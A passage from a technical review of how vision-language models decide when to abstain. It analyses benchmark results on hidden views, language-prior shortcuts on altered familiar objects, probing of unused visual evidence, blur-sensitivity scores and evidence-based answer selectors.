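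When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5, the best threshold withheld 76.6% of its answers to unanswerable document questions but only 5.5% on the exams. On the exams, it gave high ratings whether or not the question was answerable. Sampling ten answers and abstaining when no answer had a majority did worse than chance on the exams, probably because many of the wrong answers recurred across samples.

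Claude did best on the exams when asked to reason, before answering, about whether the evidence was available. It then abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. On the documents, the same instruction raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 82.8% but cut accuracy on answerable ones to 46.4%. Using a separate model call to check each answer also made Claude abstain on most of the unanswerable document questions (85.2%), but cut accuracy on the answerable ones from 67.3% to 46.2%.

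The type of damage made a large difference. These figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the strict prompt and step-by-step reasoning:

| Damage | Questions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Exams: question rewritten to need unavailable information | 65 | 78.5% |
| Exams: several answers equally defensible | 48 | 45.8% |
| Exams: figure blurred, darkened or obstructed | 60 | 43.3% |
| Exams: part of the figure masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2% |
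| Documents: text masked or page hidden | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents: numbers or table columns altered | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents: question about a period not covered | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents: contradictory captions or units | 85 | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues summarise this by saying that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. The results on documents fit this fairly well, but the results on exams do not, because there the model abstained least often when part of a figure was missing, which is a case of absent evidence. Their more detailed explanation, that the model abstains when the input makes the gap obvious, fits both sets better. A missing page is more obvious than a masked corner of a figure, because the rest of the figure is still recognisable.

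Abstaining also requires knowing something about what sufficient evidence looks like. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) tested VLMs on anomalous and ambiguous images. On natural images such as those in ImageNet, prompting the models to abstain when uncertain gave near-perfect results in several settings. The prompt did not work for classifying galaxy shapes, where the models lacked the specialist knowledge to tell a clear case from an unclear one. Wang and Nalisnick propose using the diversity of a model's captions for an image to predict, without labelled data, whether the model will abstain successfully.

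### Hidden and misleading views

A photograph can also lack evidence because of where the camera was placed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, isolated this effect in a simulator by keeping a room fixed and changing only the view. In one set of tests, they put furniture between the camera and a target object. When less than 5% of the target was visible, the correct answer to questions about the object's position, distance or size was "Cannot determine".

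In another set of questions, the camera was moved close to one of two similar objects, such as two chairs, so that the objects' apparent sizes contradicted their real ones. The last three columns of the table cover these questions. "Misled" means the model gave the answer suggested by apparent size.

| Model | Right, answerable | Abstained, target hidden | Right, misleading view | Abstained, misleading view | Misled |
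|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% | 3.8% | 27.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% | 22.8% | 16.4% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 29.0% | 0.8% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 15.0% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.9% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 15.6% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
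| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 32.5% | 4.8% | 57.7% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 22.6% | 6.2% | 68.4% |

When the target was hidden, three models, including GPT-5.4, chose "Cannot determine" less often than random choice would. Yet the models did well when asked whether the target was visible. They could often report that an object was hidden and still answer a question about where it was, so the failure came partly from the decision to answer, not only from perception.

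Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off in which models abstain more by becoming more conservative overall. GPT-4o fits this pattern, as it abstained the most and had the lowest accuracy. GPT-5-mini also fits it when prompted to assess visibility first. Its abstention rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Gemini-3.0-Flash is an exception because it ranked second in both abstention and accuracy.

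The misleading views are harder for an abstention rule to handle. The picture is complete and strongly suggests an answer, so there is little reason for confidence to fall. The more the apparent sizes conflicted with the real ones, the more often the models answered according to apparent size. Abstaining is also not always the best response, because other cues in a single image can sometimes reveal the true sizes.

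The effect also appeared when Zhang and colleagues showed models real photographs of 35 pairs of objects from different viewpoints. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers about which object was larger for 30 pairs and Gemini-2.5-Flash for 23, each time choosing the object that looked larger. The objects did not change size, so at least one of the contradictory answers for each pair must be wrong. Asking the same question about a second view, and abstaining if the answers differ, may therefore be a better check than resampling.

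### Evidence the encoder loses

Some evidence is in the image but is lost in the encoder. MMVP, a 2024 benchmark, tests for this failure with pairs of images that CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, represents similarly. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026), which is separate from the spatial study, uses MMVP as one of its test sets.

In an extreme case, two photographs of a car differ only in whether a door is slightly open, and the encoder drops that detail completely. The language model receives identical tokens for both, so it gives the same answer with the same confidence, even though the answer is right for only one of them. A selector trained on the model's internal states would also score both answers the same, so its AUROC within such pairs is exactly 0.5.

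Calibration does not help here either. If nine doors in ten are closed, a calibrated score for "closed" is 0.9. At a penalty of 3, the system would answer "closed" for every door, including the one in ten that is open.

Real encoders seldom lose a detail this completely. A model may also fail to form the information at a later stage, as seems to happen with the misleading views. Zhang and colleagues could easily read which object looked larger from the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at every stage, but they could read which object really was larger only slightly better than chance. Even a better abstention score computed from those states would have little information to use.

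### Evidence the model encodes but does not use

The answer alone does not reveal whether a model lacked the evidence or failed to use it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, call the latter a visual-utilisation failure and estimate how often it happens. They asked two older open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in everyday photographs. Their probe, VELens, works as follows for a question such as "What is the color of the traffic light?":

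1. Human annotations give the right answer, say red, and a box around the traffic light.
2. At each layer of the language model, the method takes the visual tokens inside the box and applies the model's output head, the component that normally scores every possible next word. This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary for each token.
3. For each token, it calculates the share of rival colour words that rank below "red". The average over the box is that layer's score.
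4. A logistic regression, trained on labelled examples, combines the scores from all the layers and decides whether evidence for "red" is present.
5. A second probe decides whether the model has located the traffic light. The best version uses the attention that the words "traffic light" pay to the box.

The visual tokens come before the question in the sequence, and each token can depend only on earlier ones, so the information the probe finds in them comes from the image, not the question. On held-out examples, the two probes together had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

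Both probes found their evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. But a probe can see evidence that is not there, so Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, and let m be the share in which the probe finds none. They then add noise to the object, enough to weaken the evidence but not to change the right answer, and call the share in which the probe now finds none m′. They assume that when the evidence is truly absent, the probe finds none at least as often as it does on the noisy images. The share of errors without encoded evidence is 1 − μ, so

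m ≥ m′(1 − μ), which gives μ ≥ 1 − m/m′.

For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the published lower bound is 77.5%, which implies an m′ of about 69%. For Qwen, m is 30.0% and the bound is 61.0%, which implies an m′ of about 77%.

The bound depends on an assumption that nobody can check directly, because we can't observe whether the evidence is truly absent. The assumption is, in effect, that the probe raises a false alarm in at most 31% of LLaVA's errors without encoded evidence, and in at most 23% of Qwen's. If the false-alarm rate is f, the bound becomes 1 − m/(1 − f). Most of LLaVA's errors would still be utilisation failures unless f exceeded about 69%. For Qwen the limit is 40%, so the conclusion is less secure.

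The probe tests whether the correct colour ranks well against its rivals, but does not require it to rank above the colour the model gave. Some of the errors may therefore involve weak or conflicting evidence rather than a failure to use clear evidence.

Veikherman and colleagues then tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing the attention paid to the object's box. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence, and 12% of the others. The difference supports their account, but three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained. The intervention also requires the object's location, and it made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong.

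### Does the encoded evidence matter?

A probe shows that information can be read from a model's states, but not that the model's output depends on it. Zhang tested this in three VLMs on the yes/no questions from POPE by applying the output head to the middle layers at the position where the model is about to answer. In 68–91% of errors, at least one of those layers ranked the right answer first.

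Zhang then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input and checks whether the answer changes. Replacing the state of a whole layer at one position corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and at most one of 50 in InternVL3-8B. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer has no causal effect at that level. However, patching a single attention head in InternVL3 corrected 26% of errors.

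Zhang reports that the middle layers indicated "yes" in 95–100% of the cases where the model wrongly answered "no", but indicated "no" in fewer than 5% of the cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Neither figure is strong evidence about unused visual information, because layers that nearly always indicate "yes", whatever the image, would produce the same pattern. On MMVP, which does not use yes/no questions in this way, the right answer ranked first in only 29.5% of LLaVA's errors.

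The patching test has a more basic problem, which is that we would expect almost no corrections whether or not the middle layers matter. To avoid simply copying the right answer across, Zhang takes the replacement state from a question with the opposite right answer. If the model wrongly answers "yes" when the right answer is "no", the replacement comes from a question to which it correctly answered "yes". Even if that state completely controlled the output, the model would still answer "yes", which would not count as a correction.

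Other patching experiments do find effects. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) replaced the states of entire sequences in nine VLMs. Image tokens accounted for most of the effect, while patching only the text tokens changed 0–2% of answers. The paper found that visual information is spread across the sequence, so replacing one position, as Zhang did, can miss it. But the whole-sequence replacements moved models away from the answer the image supported, never towards it. They therefore show that image tokens affect the output, but do not show that a model can be made to use evidence it has ignored.

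The effect of patching also depends on the layer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count shapes, patching in the token of an extra shape changed the count from one to two only in early layers. A null result in the middle layers therefore does not rule out an effect in other layers.

The attention experiment is still the best evidence that unused information matters, and its effect was modest. VELens cannot yet be used for abstention because it must be given the right answer and the object's location. A practical version might test every candidate colour and withhold the model's answer if another colour had stronger support in the visual tokens. That would use information that the answer's probability may not reflect.

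### Repairing an answer instead of withholding it

Abstention treats all these errors alike, although some could be fixed. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, try to predict what will go wrong before the model answers, and then choose a remedy. Their questions require recognising something in a picture and knowing a fact about it, such as the region an insect comes from. They removed every question that any of their four VLMs could answer from a white canvas. A sequence of tests then sorts the remaining cases:

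1. The model says whether the picture shows the named insect, and then whether it shows each of three others. It must answer "yes" to the true name and "no" to the rest.
2. If it fails, the case counts as an unknown entity. To create cases with poor visual evidence, Vo and colleagues took pictures the model did recognise and degraded them until it no longer did.
3. If the model recognises the insect, it answers the original question.
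4. If that answer is wrong, the question names the insect and the model tries again. A right answer now means that the model knew the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer counts as an unknown fact.

Unknown facts were usually the largest group, at 51–64% of the questions about species and about 37% of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Facts that the model could retrieve only after the question named the subject made up another 13–21%. These resemble utilisation failures, since the model can recognise the subject and has stored the fact but does not connect the two.

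Vo and colleagues trained probes on internal states from before the answer begins, and compared the probes with confidence scores computed from the answer. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the four models, where 100 is a perfect score.

| Decision | Chance | Best confidence score | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the subject? | 74.5 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
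| Is the picture degraded, or the subject unknown? | 31.4 | 34.0 | 97.0 |
| If it recognises the subject, will it answer correctly? | 29.6 | 31.4 | 62.7 |
| If not, would naming the subject help? | 49.8 | 52.4 | 53.5 |

The third row matters most for abstention. The best confidence score was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a probe on the last few prompt tokens did far better. Training explains part of the difference, because a trained detector that used the finished answer's probabilities and attention reached 56.2. The result still fits what Whitehead and colleagues found with their selector.

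The probe may have reached the 97.0 in the second row by detecting image damage rather than measuring whether enough evidence remains. All the pictures in the "degraded" group had artificial blur, noise or compression, while those in the "unknown" group were clean. Detecting damage would still be useful for deciding when to ask for a better photograph.

The system uses these predictions to choose a repair for GPT-5 to carry out: restoring the picture, identifying the subject, rewriting the question to name it, or supplying relevant facts. The original VLM then answers again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points, for example from 6.3% to 45.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B on the species questions.

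Much of this gain probably comes from GPT-5's knowledge, since supplying missing facts accounted for the largest share in most settings. The experiment shows that repairs can correct many answers. However, Vo and colleagues do not report results for having GPT-5 supply facts for every question, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from predicting the right type of failure.

Chow's rule also applies to repaired answers, but if a repair deducts k points from the score, the required probability of being right rises from c/(1 + c) to (c + k)/(1 + c). With no deduction and a penalty of c = 1, answering every question scores better than never answering only if the repaired system is right more than half the time. The four models meet this threshold on questions about celebrities and landmarks, where they are right 55–64% of the time, but not on questions about species, where they are right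 40–47% of the time. At a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, so answering every question scores worse than never answering on both sets. The repairs make the system much better, but it still needs to abstain when its new answer is doubtful.

Repairing an image can also hide the reason to doubt an answer. When a picture is degraded, GPT-5 generates a restored version that replaces the original. This may work for a famous landmark, whose usual appearance is well known, but it cannot recover the digits on a blurred milk carton. A sharp image with invented digits could make the VLM more confident in a wrong date. When the digits are unreadable, the system should abstain or ask for another photograph.

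When the user or a robot can obtain new evidence, doing so is safer. In the spatial tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding a better view of the two objects raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 51%. Adding a depth map to the original misleading view raised it only to 33%, and also raised the share of misled answers from 57% to 65%.

The model must first detect that it needs another view. GPT-5.4 chose the most informative of five views 70.9% of the time when asked to pick one. In a second test, it could succeed either by answering correctly from the current view or by abstaining and then choosing a better one. It did so in 28.5% of cases, slightly less than the 30% expected from random choices.

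## Errors from answering without using the image

A model that calls a blue banana yellow has taken a language shortcut: it answered from what is typical instead of from the image. Abstention is particularly poor at removing these errors because the expectation that produces the wrong answer also makes the model confident in it.

### How a prior creates both the answer and the confidence

A prior is what the model expects before it takes the image into account. A simplified calculation shows its double effect. Suppose the model chooses between two colours by adding two terms on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)):

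log-odds of "yellow" = prior + w × image evidence.

The weight w is 1 if the model uses the image fully and 0 if the model ignores it. If the model expects 99% of bananas to be yellow, the prior term is ln 99 ≈ 4.6. In this example, a clear photo of a yellow banana contributes +6 and a clear photo of a blue one contributes −6.

| Weight on the image | Blue banana | Yellow banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "blue", 0.80 | "yellow", above 0.99 |
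| 0.2 | "yellow", 0.97 | "yellow", above 0.99 |
| 0 | "yellow", 0.99 | "yellow", 0.99 |

At an image weight of 0.2, the model gives the wrong answer about the banana a probability of 0.97. For a T-shirt that is equally likely to be either colour, the prior term is zero and the image contributes 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the right answer has a probability of only 0.77. Any threshold that withholds the wrong answer about the banana therefore also withholds the right answer about the T-shirt.

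A stronger prior makes the model both more likely to make this mistake and more confident in it. If the prior is that 99.9% of bananas are yellow, the probability assigned to the wrong answer rises from 0.97 to above 0.99.

The blue banana still scores slightly lower than the yellow one at a weight of 0.2, so a threshold just for questions about banana colour could separate them, but a single threshold for all questions cannot. At a weight of 0, the two score the same, so no threshold can separate them. Sampling several answers doesn't help much either, since ten samples at a probability of 0.97 would all be "yellow" nearly three times in four.

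### Altered versions of familiar things

A shortcut and a careful look give the same answer on ordinary photographs, so researchers alter familiar things to make the answers differ. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards, among other changes. They asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?". People reviewed the generated pictures and rejected any that were poor or debatable.

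Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. They knew the usual counts, so they could have answered without counting. The table gives their average results on the test images, and its last column gives the share of answers that matched what a prior would suggest.

| Test images | Right | Expected answer |
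|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | 17.1% | 75.7% |

The illusions row includes the original versions, where the well-known answer is right. Accuracy on the altered versions alone was 23.7%. The grids row used new designs, so the expected answer came from the neighbouring cells in the picture, not from anything the model had memorised.

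Vo, Dang and colleagues also asked two of the models each question five times and recorded the confidence the models stated. Sonnet 3.7 was right 16% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 98% and agreement between its runs was 95%. o4-mini was right 20% of the time, with stated confidence of 85% and agreement of 91%.

These averages limit how low the wrong answers can score on average, though they do not show how well either score ranks the answers. Even if all of Sonnet's right answers had 100% confidence, its wrong ones would average (97.8 − 16.2)/83.8 = 97%. The same calculation for agreement gives 94%. An operator who required 90% confidence or 90% agreement would therefore accept most of these errors.

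### Is it the prior or poor counting?

VLMs are often bad at counting, so some of these errors might have nothing to do with priors. When Vo, Dang and colleagues removed the background from the pictures, the share of expected answers fell by 41 points, but accuracy rose by only 21. The other 20 points went to different wrong answers, so the models still often miscounted without the background to cue the prior. The pictures were not too hard, since people who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 94% of the time.

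They also trained a probe on the vision encoder of a small VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The probe was 95% accurate, while the full VLM scored 50%, or chance, because it nearly always answered "four". They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

The conclusion is plausible, but two things weaken it. First, an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise edited pictures. Second, on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, where the model has no familiar subject to rely on, a probe on the language model's last layer was 100% accurate while the VLM reached only 66%. So the model can fail to use what it encodes even without a strong prior, as the VELens results also suggested.

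*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) makes counting easier by using mostly small counts. It has 554 pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual count. Each question had four options, so if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong ones, about a third would have been the usual count.

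The models gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64–67% of cases), as in a picture of a three-legged animal, than when the picture had extra parts (22–36%). Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models seem to recall the usual count after recognising the subject in the picture, even when the question doesn't name it.

### Newer models

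Newer models do better on these tests but still make the same kind of error. On the 2025 benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30.7%, with a particularly large gain on chess pieces, while Grok 4 scored 17.7%, no better than the older models. Alzahrani and colleagues tested several 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest accuracy of any model tested on normal images (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones. The open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B reached 64.6% and 62.1% on altered images.

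Alzahrani and colleagues ran their models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered images by an average of only 3.8 points. The comparison did not include the closed models. Telling the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw added 4.3 points.

Showing the model the original picture alongside the altered one also helps only a little. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested this with GPT-5, and accuracy rose from about 15% to 27% on counting and by an average of 8 points across five domains.

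Asking a model to check its own answer has a similarly small effect. When Vo, Dang and colleagues asked the five models they tested to double-check, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. An abstention rule that relies on the model changing its answer would therefore miss most of these errors.

### When a stricter threshold lowers accuracy

Raising the threshold can even lower accuracy on the inputs where a shortcut misleads. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) explains when this happens in classifiers that rely on a spurious cue, a feature that usually goes with the right label but does not determine it. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier may look for the tube on the X-ray. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

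Their analysis uses the margin of each answer. For a choice between two labels, they define confidence as ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen label. It is 0 when p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 1. The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold τ, the system gives right answers for margins of at least τ, gives wrong answers for margins of −τ or less, and abstains in between. If F(m) is the share of answers with a margin of m or less, the accuracy of the released answers is

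A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

A threshold just above zero withholds only answers whose margins are very close to zero on either side, so about half of them are right. Removing them raises the group's accuracy if it is above 50% and lowers it if it is below 50%, because in that case the withheld answers are right more often than the rest.

Jones and colleagues prove that this direction continues at every higher threshold if the margin distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of F is concave below the mean. Normal distributions and symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions meet both conditions. For such distributions, a stricter threshold steadily raises accuracy if the accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

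Suppose there are 900 questions about ordinary objects and 100 about altered ones. The margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is +1.5 for the ordinary objects and −0.5 for the altered ones.

| Threshold τ | As a probability | Ordinary, answered | Ordinary, right | Altered, answered | Altered, right | All, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 900 | 93.3% | 100 | 30.9% | 87.1% |
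| 0.5 | 0.73 | 778 | 97.4% | 66 | 24.1% | 91.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 628 | 99.1% | 38 | 17.8% | 94.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 451 | 99.7% | 18 | 12.5% | 96.4% |

Overall accuracy rises at every step, so a developer who looks only at the last column would keep raising the threshold. But accuracy on the altered objects falls from 31% to 12.5%, so the remaining answers about them are less trustworthy. Raising the threshold also reduces the number of wrong answers about altered objects from 69 to 16, though these now make up 93% of all errors, up from 53%.

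Results on five real datasets were less uniform. In a set of celebrity photos where the task was to identify hair colour, with gender as the misleading cue, accuracy on the worst group fell as the threshold rose. In three others, including the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the fifth, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at half coverage rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst, so abstention widened the gap between the two groups even though it helped both.

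The theory suggests that a stricter threshold would lower accuracy on the altered objects in the 2025 benchmark, where models were right only 17% of the time, and would do little on *CounterCount*, where average accuracy is close to 50%. This is a prediction because the published averages do not show whether the margins are roughly symmetric. Jones and colleagues also studied classifiers, not models that generate text.

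One remedy is to train the model to minimise its error on the worst group instead of its average error. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and a stricter threshold then helped every group. But the training requires group labels, so the developer must already know which cue misleads the model.

### Blurring the evidence to see if the answer changes

If the output probabilities can't reveal a shortcut, another approach is to change the image and see whether they move. A model that reads the colour from the picture should become less sure when the banana disappears. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* turns this idea into a score for each answer, the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI):

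1. A parser picks out the main noun phrase in the question, such as "the spoon".
2. An object detector draws a box around that object, and a segmentation model refines the box to the object's outline. If the detector finds nothing with confidence, the method uses the whole image.
3. The method blurs the selected region and leaves the rest of the picture sharp.
4. The VLM computes its next-token probabilities twice, once for the original image (P) and once for the blurred one (Q).
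5. The index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another: VSI = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all possible tokens t.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 on the original image and 0.98 on the blurred one, with the rest on "no". The index is 0.97 ln(0.97/0.98) + 0.03 ln(0.03/0.02), or about 0.002. If "yes" instead falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the index is about 0.53. The paper calls an answer insensitive if its index is below 0.05.

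Across six open VLMs and three benchmarks (POPE, MMVP and HallusionBench), 40–97% of answers were insensitive by this definition, depending on the model and benchmark. The same questions tended to be insensitive for different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. A second VLM may therefore be a poor check on the first, because both may be insensitive to the same details.

The paper then tests whether the vision encoders registered the blur. On 83 questions with a low index for Qwen3-VL, probes trained on each model's encoder told blurred images from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy, but blurring changed the models' top answer on only 2–11% of these questions. On questions with a high index, the probes were 86–91% accurate, and blurring changed the answers more often.

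In six examples, three models gave wrong answers with a probability above 0.99 and an index below 0.01. They denied that plainly visible objects were present, or misread colours. No useful threshold on token probability could withhold such answers. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that the failure exists but not how common it is.

### What insensitivity does and does not mean

The 40–97% range is the share of answers that were insensitive to blurring one region, not the share given without using the image. When the method blurred the whole image, only 6% of Qwen3-VL's answers were insensitive, compared with 42% for the regional blur. So the model nearly always used something in the image, but often not the region the detector had selected. The highest shares came from HallusionBench, whose charts and diagrams are hard for the detector.

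An answer that does not change when the image is blurred can also be reasonable. A blurred blue banana is still blue, so a model that reads its colour correctly should give the same answer. The paper argues that the blur was strong enough because the probes could detect it, but detecting blur does not show that the blur removed the information needed for the answer.

The paper also subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66–0.71. This gap looks larger than it should, because a probe that only guessed would be right half the time and still give a gap of about 0.4 or more.

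The most important test for abstention is whether the index ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the results are mixed. The paper compared token probability, the index and various combinations for each model on each benchmark, 18 cases in all. Token probability alone was best in ten cases, a combination that included the index in seven, and the index alone in one. For LLaVA-NeXT on POPE, token probability had an AUROC of 0.85, while the regional index had 0.54. Each winner was picked after the results were known, which favours combinations because there were several to choose from.

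Answers that the index ranks as less sensitive are sometimes more accurate. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 15% of the answers in the least sensitive fifth and 25% of those in the most sensitive fifth, so an abstention rule that withheld insensitive answers would keep the less accurate ones. One possible reason is that the model gives several answers similar probabilities on hard visual questions, and a blur easily shifts those probabilities.

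The best results come from small samples. On MMStar, a benchmark of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the index had an AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-32B of 0.85 on mathematics (34 questions, 95% interval 0.73–0.94) and 0.87 on science (46 questions, 95% interval 0.78–0.95). These are the highest of 36 results (six models on six subjects), so luck probably raised them somewhat. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.29, much worse than chance. These tests blurred the whole image, so they provide little evidence about whether the model used a particular region.

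### A case where a combined signal helps

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 55% of 300 MMVP questions correctly. Its token probability ranked those answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.496. Both indices did better, with the regional index reaching 0.583 and the whole-image index 0.651.

The method combines the two indices by standardizing each one (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) and adding the results. An answer one standard deviation below average on the regional index and half a standard deviation above average on the whole-image index gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The sum had an AUROC of 0.676.

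That is a real improvement, but the combined index still ranks the wrong answer above the right one in nearly a third of pairs. Most of the gain comes from the whole-image index, and the combination does not include token probability. The method also needs two extra runs of the VLM for each question, plus the detector and the segmentation model.

The operator also has to know in advance that the index helps in this case. The paper recommends using the index as one of several components, with a threshold tuned separately for each model and type of question.

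### Judging the evidence behind an answer

A different approach is to make the model show which part of the image it used. In *SIEVES*, the VLM can zoom in on the image, and it returns the cropped pictures along with its reasoning and answer. A smaller model, the selector, then reads all of this and gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- Correctness: how likely the answer is to be right.
- Localisation: whether the crops contain the part of the image that matters. In training, a crop counted as a success if it covered at least 75% of the region that annotators had marked.
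- Coherence: whether the answer fits what the crops show. Another VLM supplied the training labels, and human judgements matched them in 92% of 200 cases.

The confidence score is a weighted sum of the scores for correctness (weight 0.6), localisation (0.3) and coherence (0.1). For example, an answer with a correctness score of 0.9 but poor evidence, with 0.2 for localisation and 0.1 for coherence, gets 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.61. A less certain answer with good evidence, with 0.8 for correctness and 0.9 for each of the other two, gets 0.48 + 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.84.

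The selector was trained only on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, a weaker open model, but it also works on closed models because it uses only visible output. The table gives coverage for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both now older models. "Correctness only" is a selector of the same size that received the same crops but was trained only to predict whether the answer was right.

| Benchmark | Error limit | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro, correctness only | Gemini 3 Pro, SIEVES |
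|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details) | 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (large images) | 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (mixed) | 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz (photos by blind users) | 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| AdVQA (adversarial questions) | 10% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

SIEVES has the higher coverage in every row, but the size of its advantage depends on the error limit. Averaged over seven limits from 1% to 30%, its gain ranged from 0.7 to 9.8 points. The 95.0% coverage is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini was already right on 94.3% of those questions and an untrained VLM asked to judge whether each answer was correct reached 93.5% coverage.

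Providing visual evidence sometimes helped more than scoring it. On AdVQA, the correctness-only selector covered 15.0% of Gemini's answers when given only text and 32.5% when the answers came with crops. Accuracy rose by about one point, so most of the coverage gain came from better ranking. The extra scores for localisation and coherence then added less than one point.

The paper also tested a threshold chosen in advance on other questions, with a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer. Over the five benchmarks, o3 averaged 12.2 points per hundred questions with SIEVES and 6.6 with the correctness-only selector, both better than never answering. The paper acknowledges that coverage remains low under strict error limits. On VizWiz, the benchmark closest to the needs of users who can't check the picture, the system answered only about one question in ten, even with a fifth of those answers allowed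 to be wrong.

The design should work better against some shortcuts than others. If a model never looks at the relevant region, the localisation score can reveal this. But if a model zooms in on the blue banana and still answers "yellow", the localisation score would be high, and only coherence and correctness could count against the answer. Coherence has a weight of 0.1, so even a coherence score of zero lowers the total by at most 0.1. The selector and the VLM that labelled its training data may also be biased towards yellow bananas. None of the five benchmarks consists of altered familiar objects, so the results do not show how well SIEVES handles them.

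### The cost of distrusting every shortcut

Most shortcut answers are right because priors reflect what is usually true, so a rule that withheld every answer that matched a prior would discard many correct ones.

In the averages from Alzahrani and colleagues, 91.6% of answers on normal images gave the usual count and were right, while 39.1% of answers on altered images gave the usual count and were wrong. At these rates, if 1% of users' photos showed objects that were unusual in this way, withholding every usual count would remove about 39 wrong answers and 9,068 right ones from every 10,000 photos, or 232 right answers for each wrong one. The rule would then raise the total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 232 times the credit for a right one. If half the photos showed unusual objects, the ratio would be 2.3. With a penalty of 3 times the credit, the rule starts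 to raise the score when about 44% of the photos show unusual objects.

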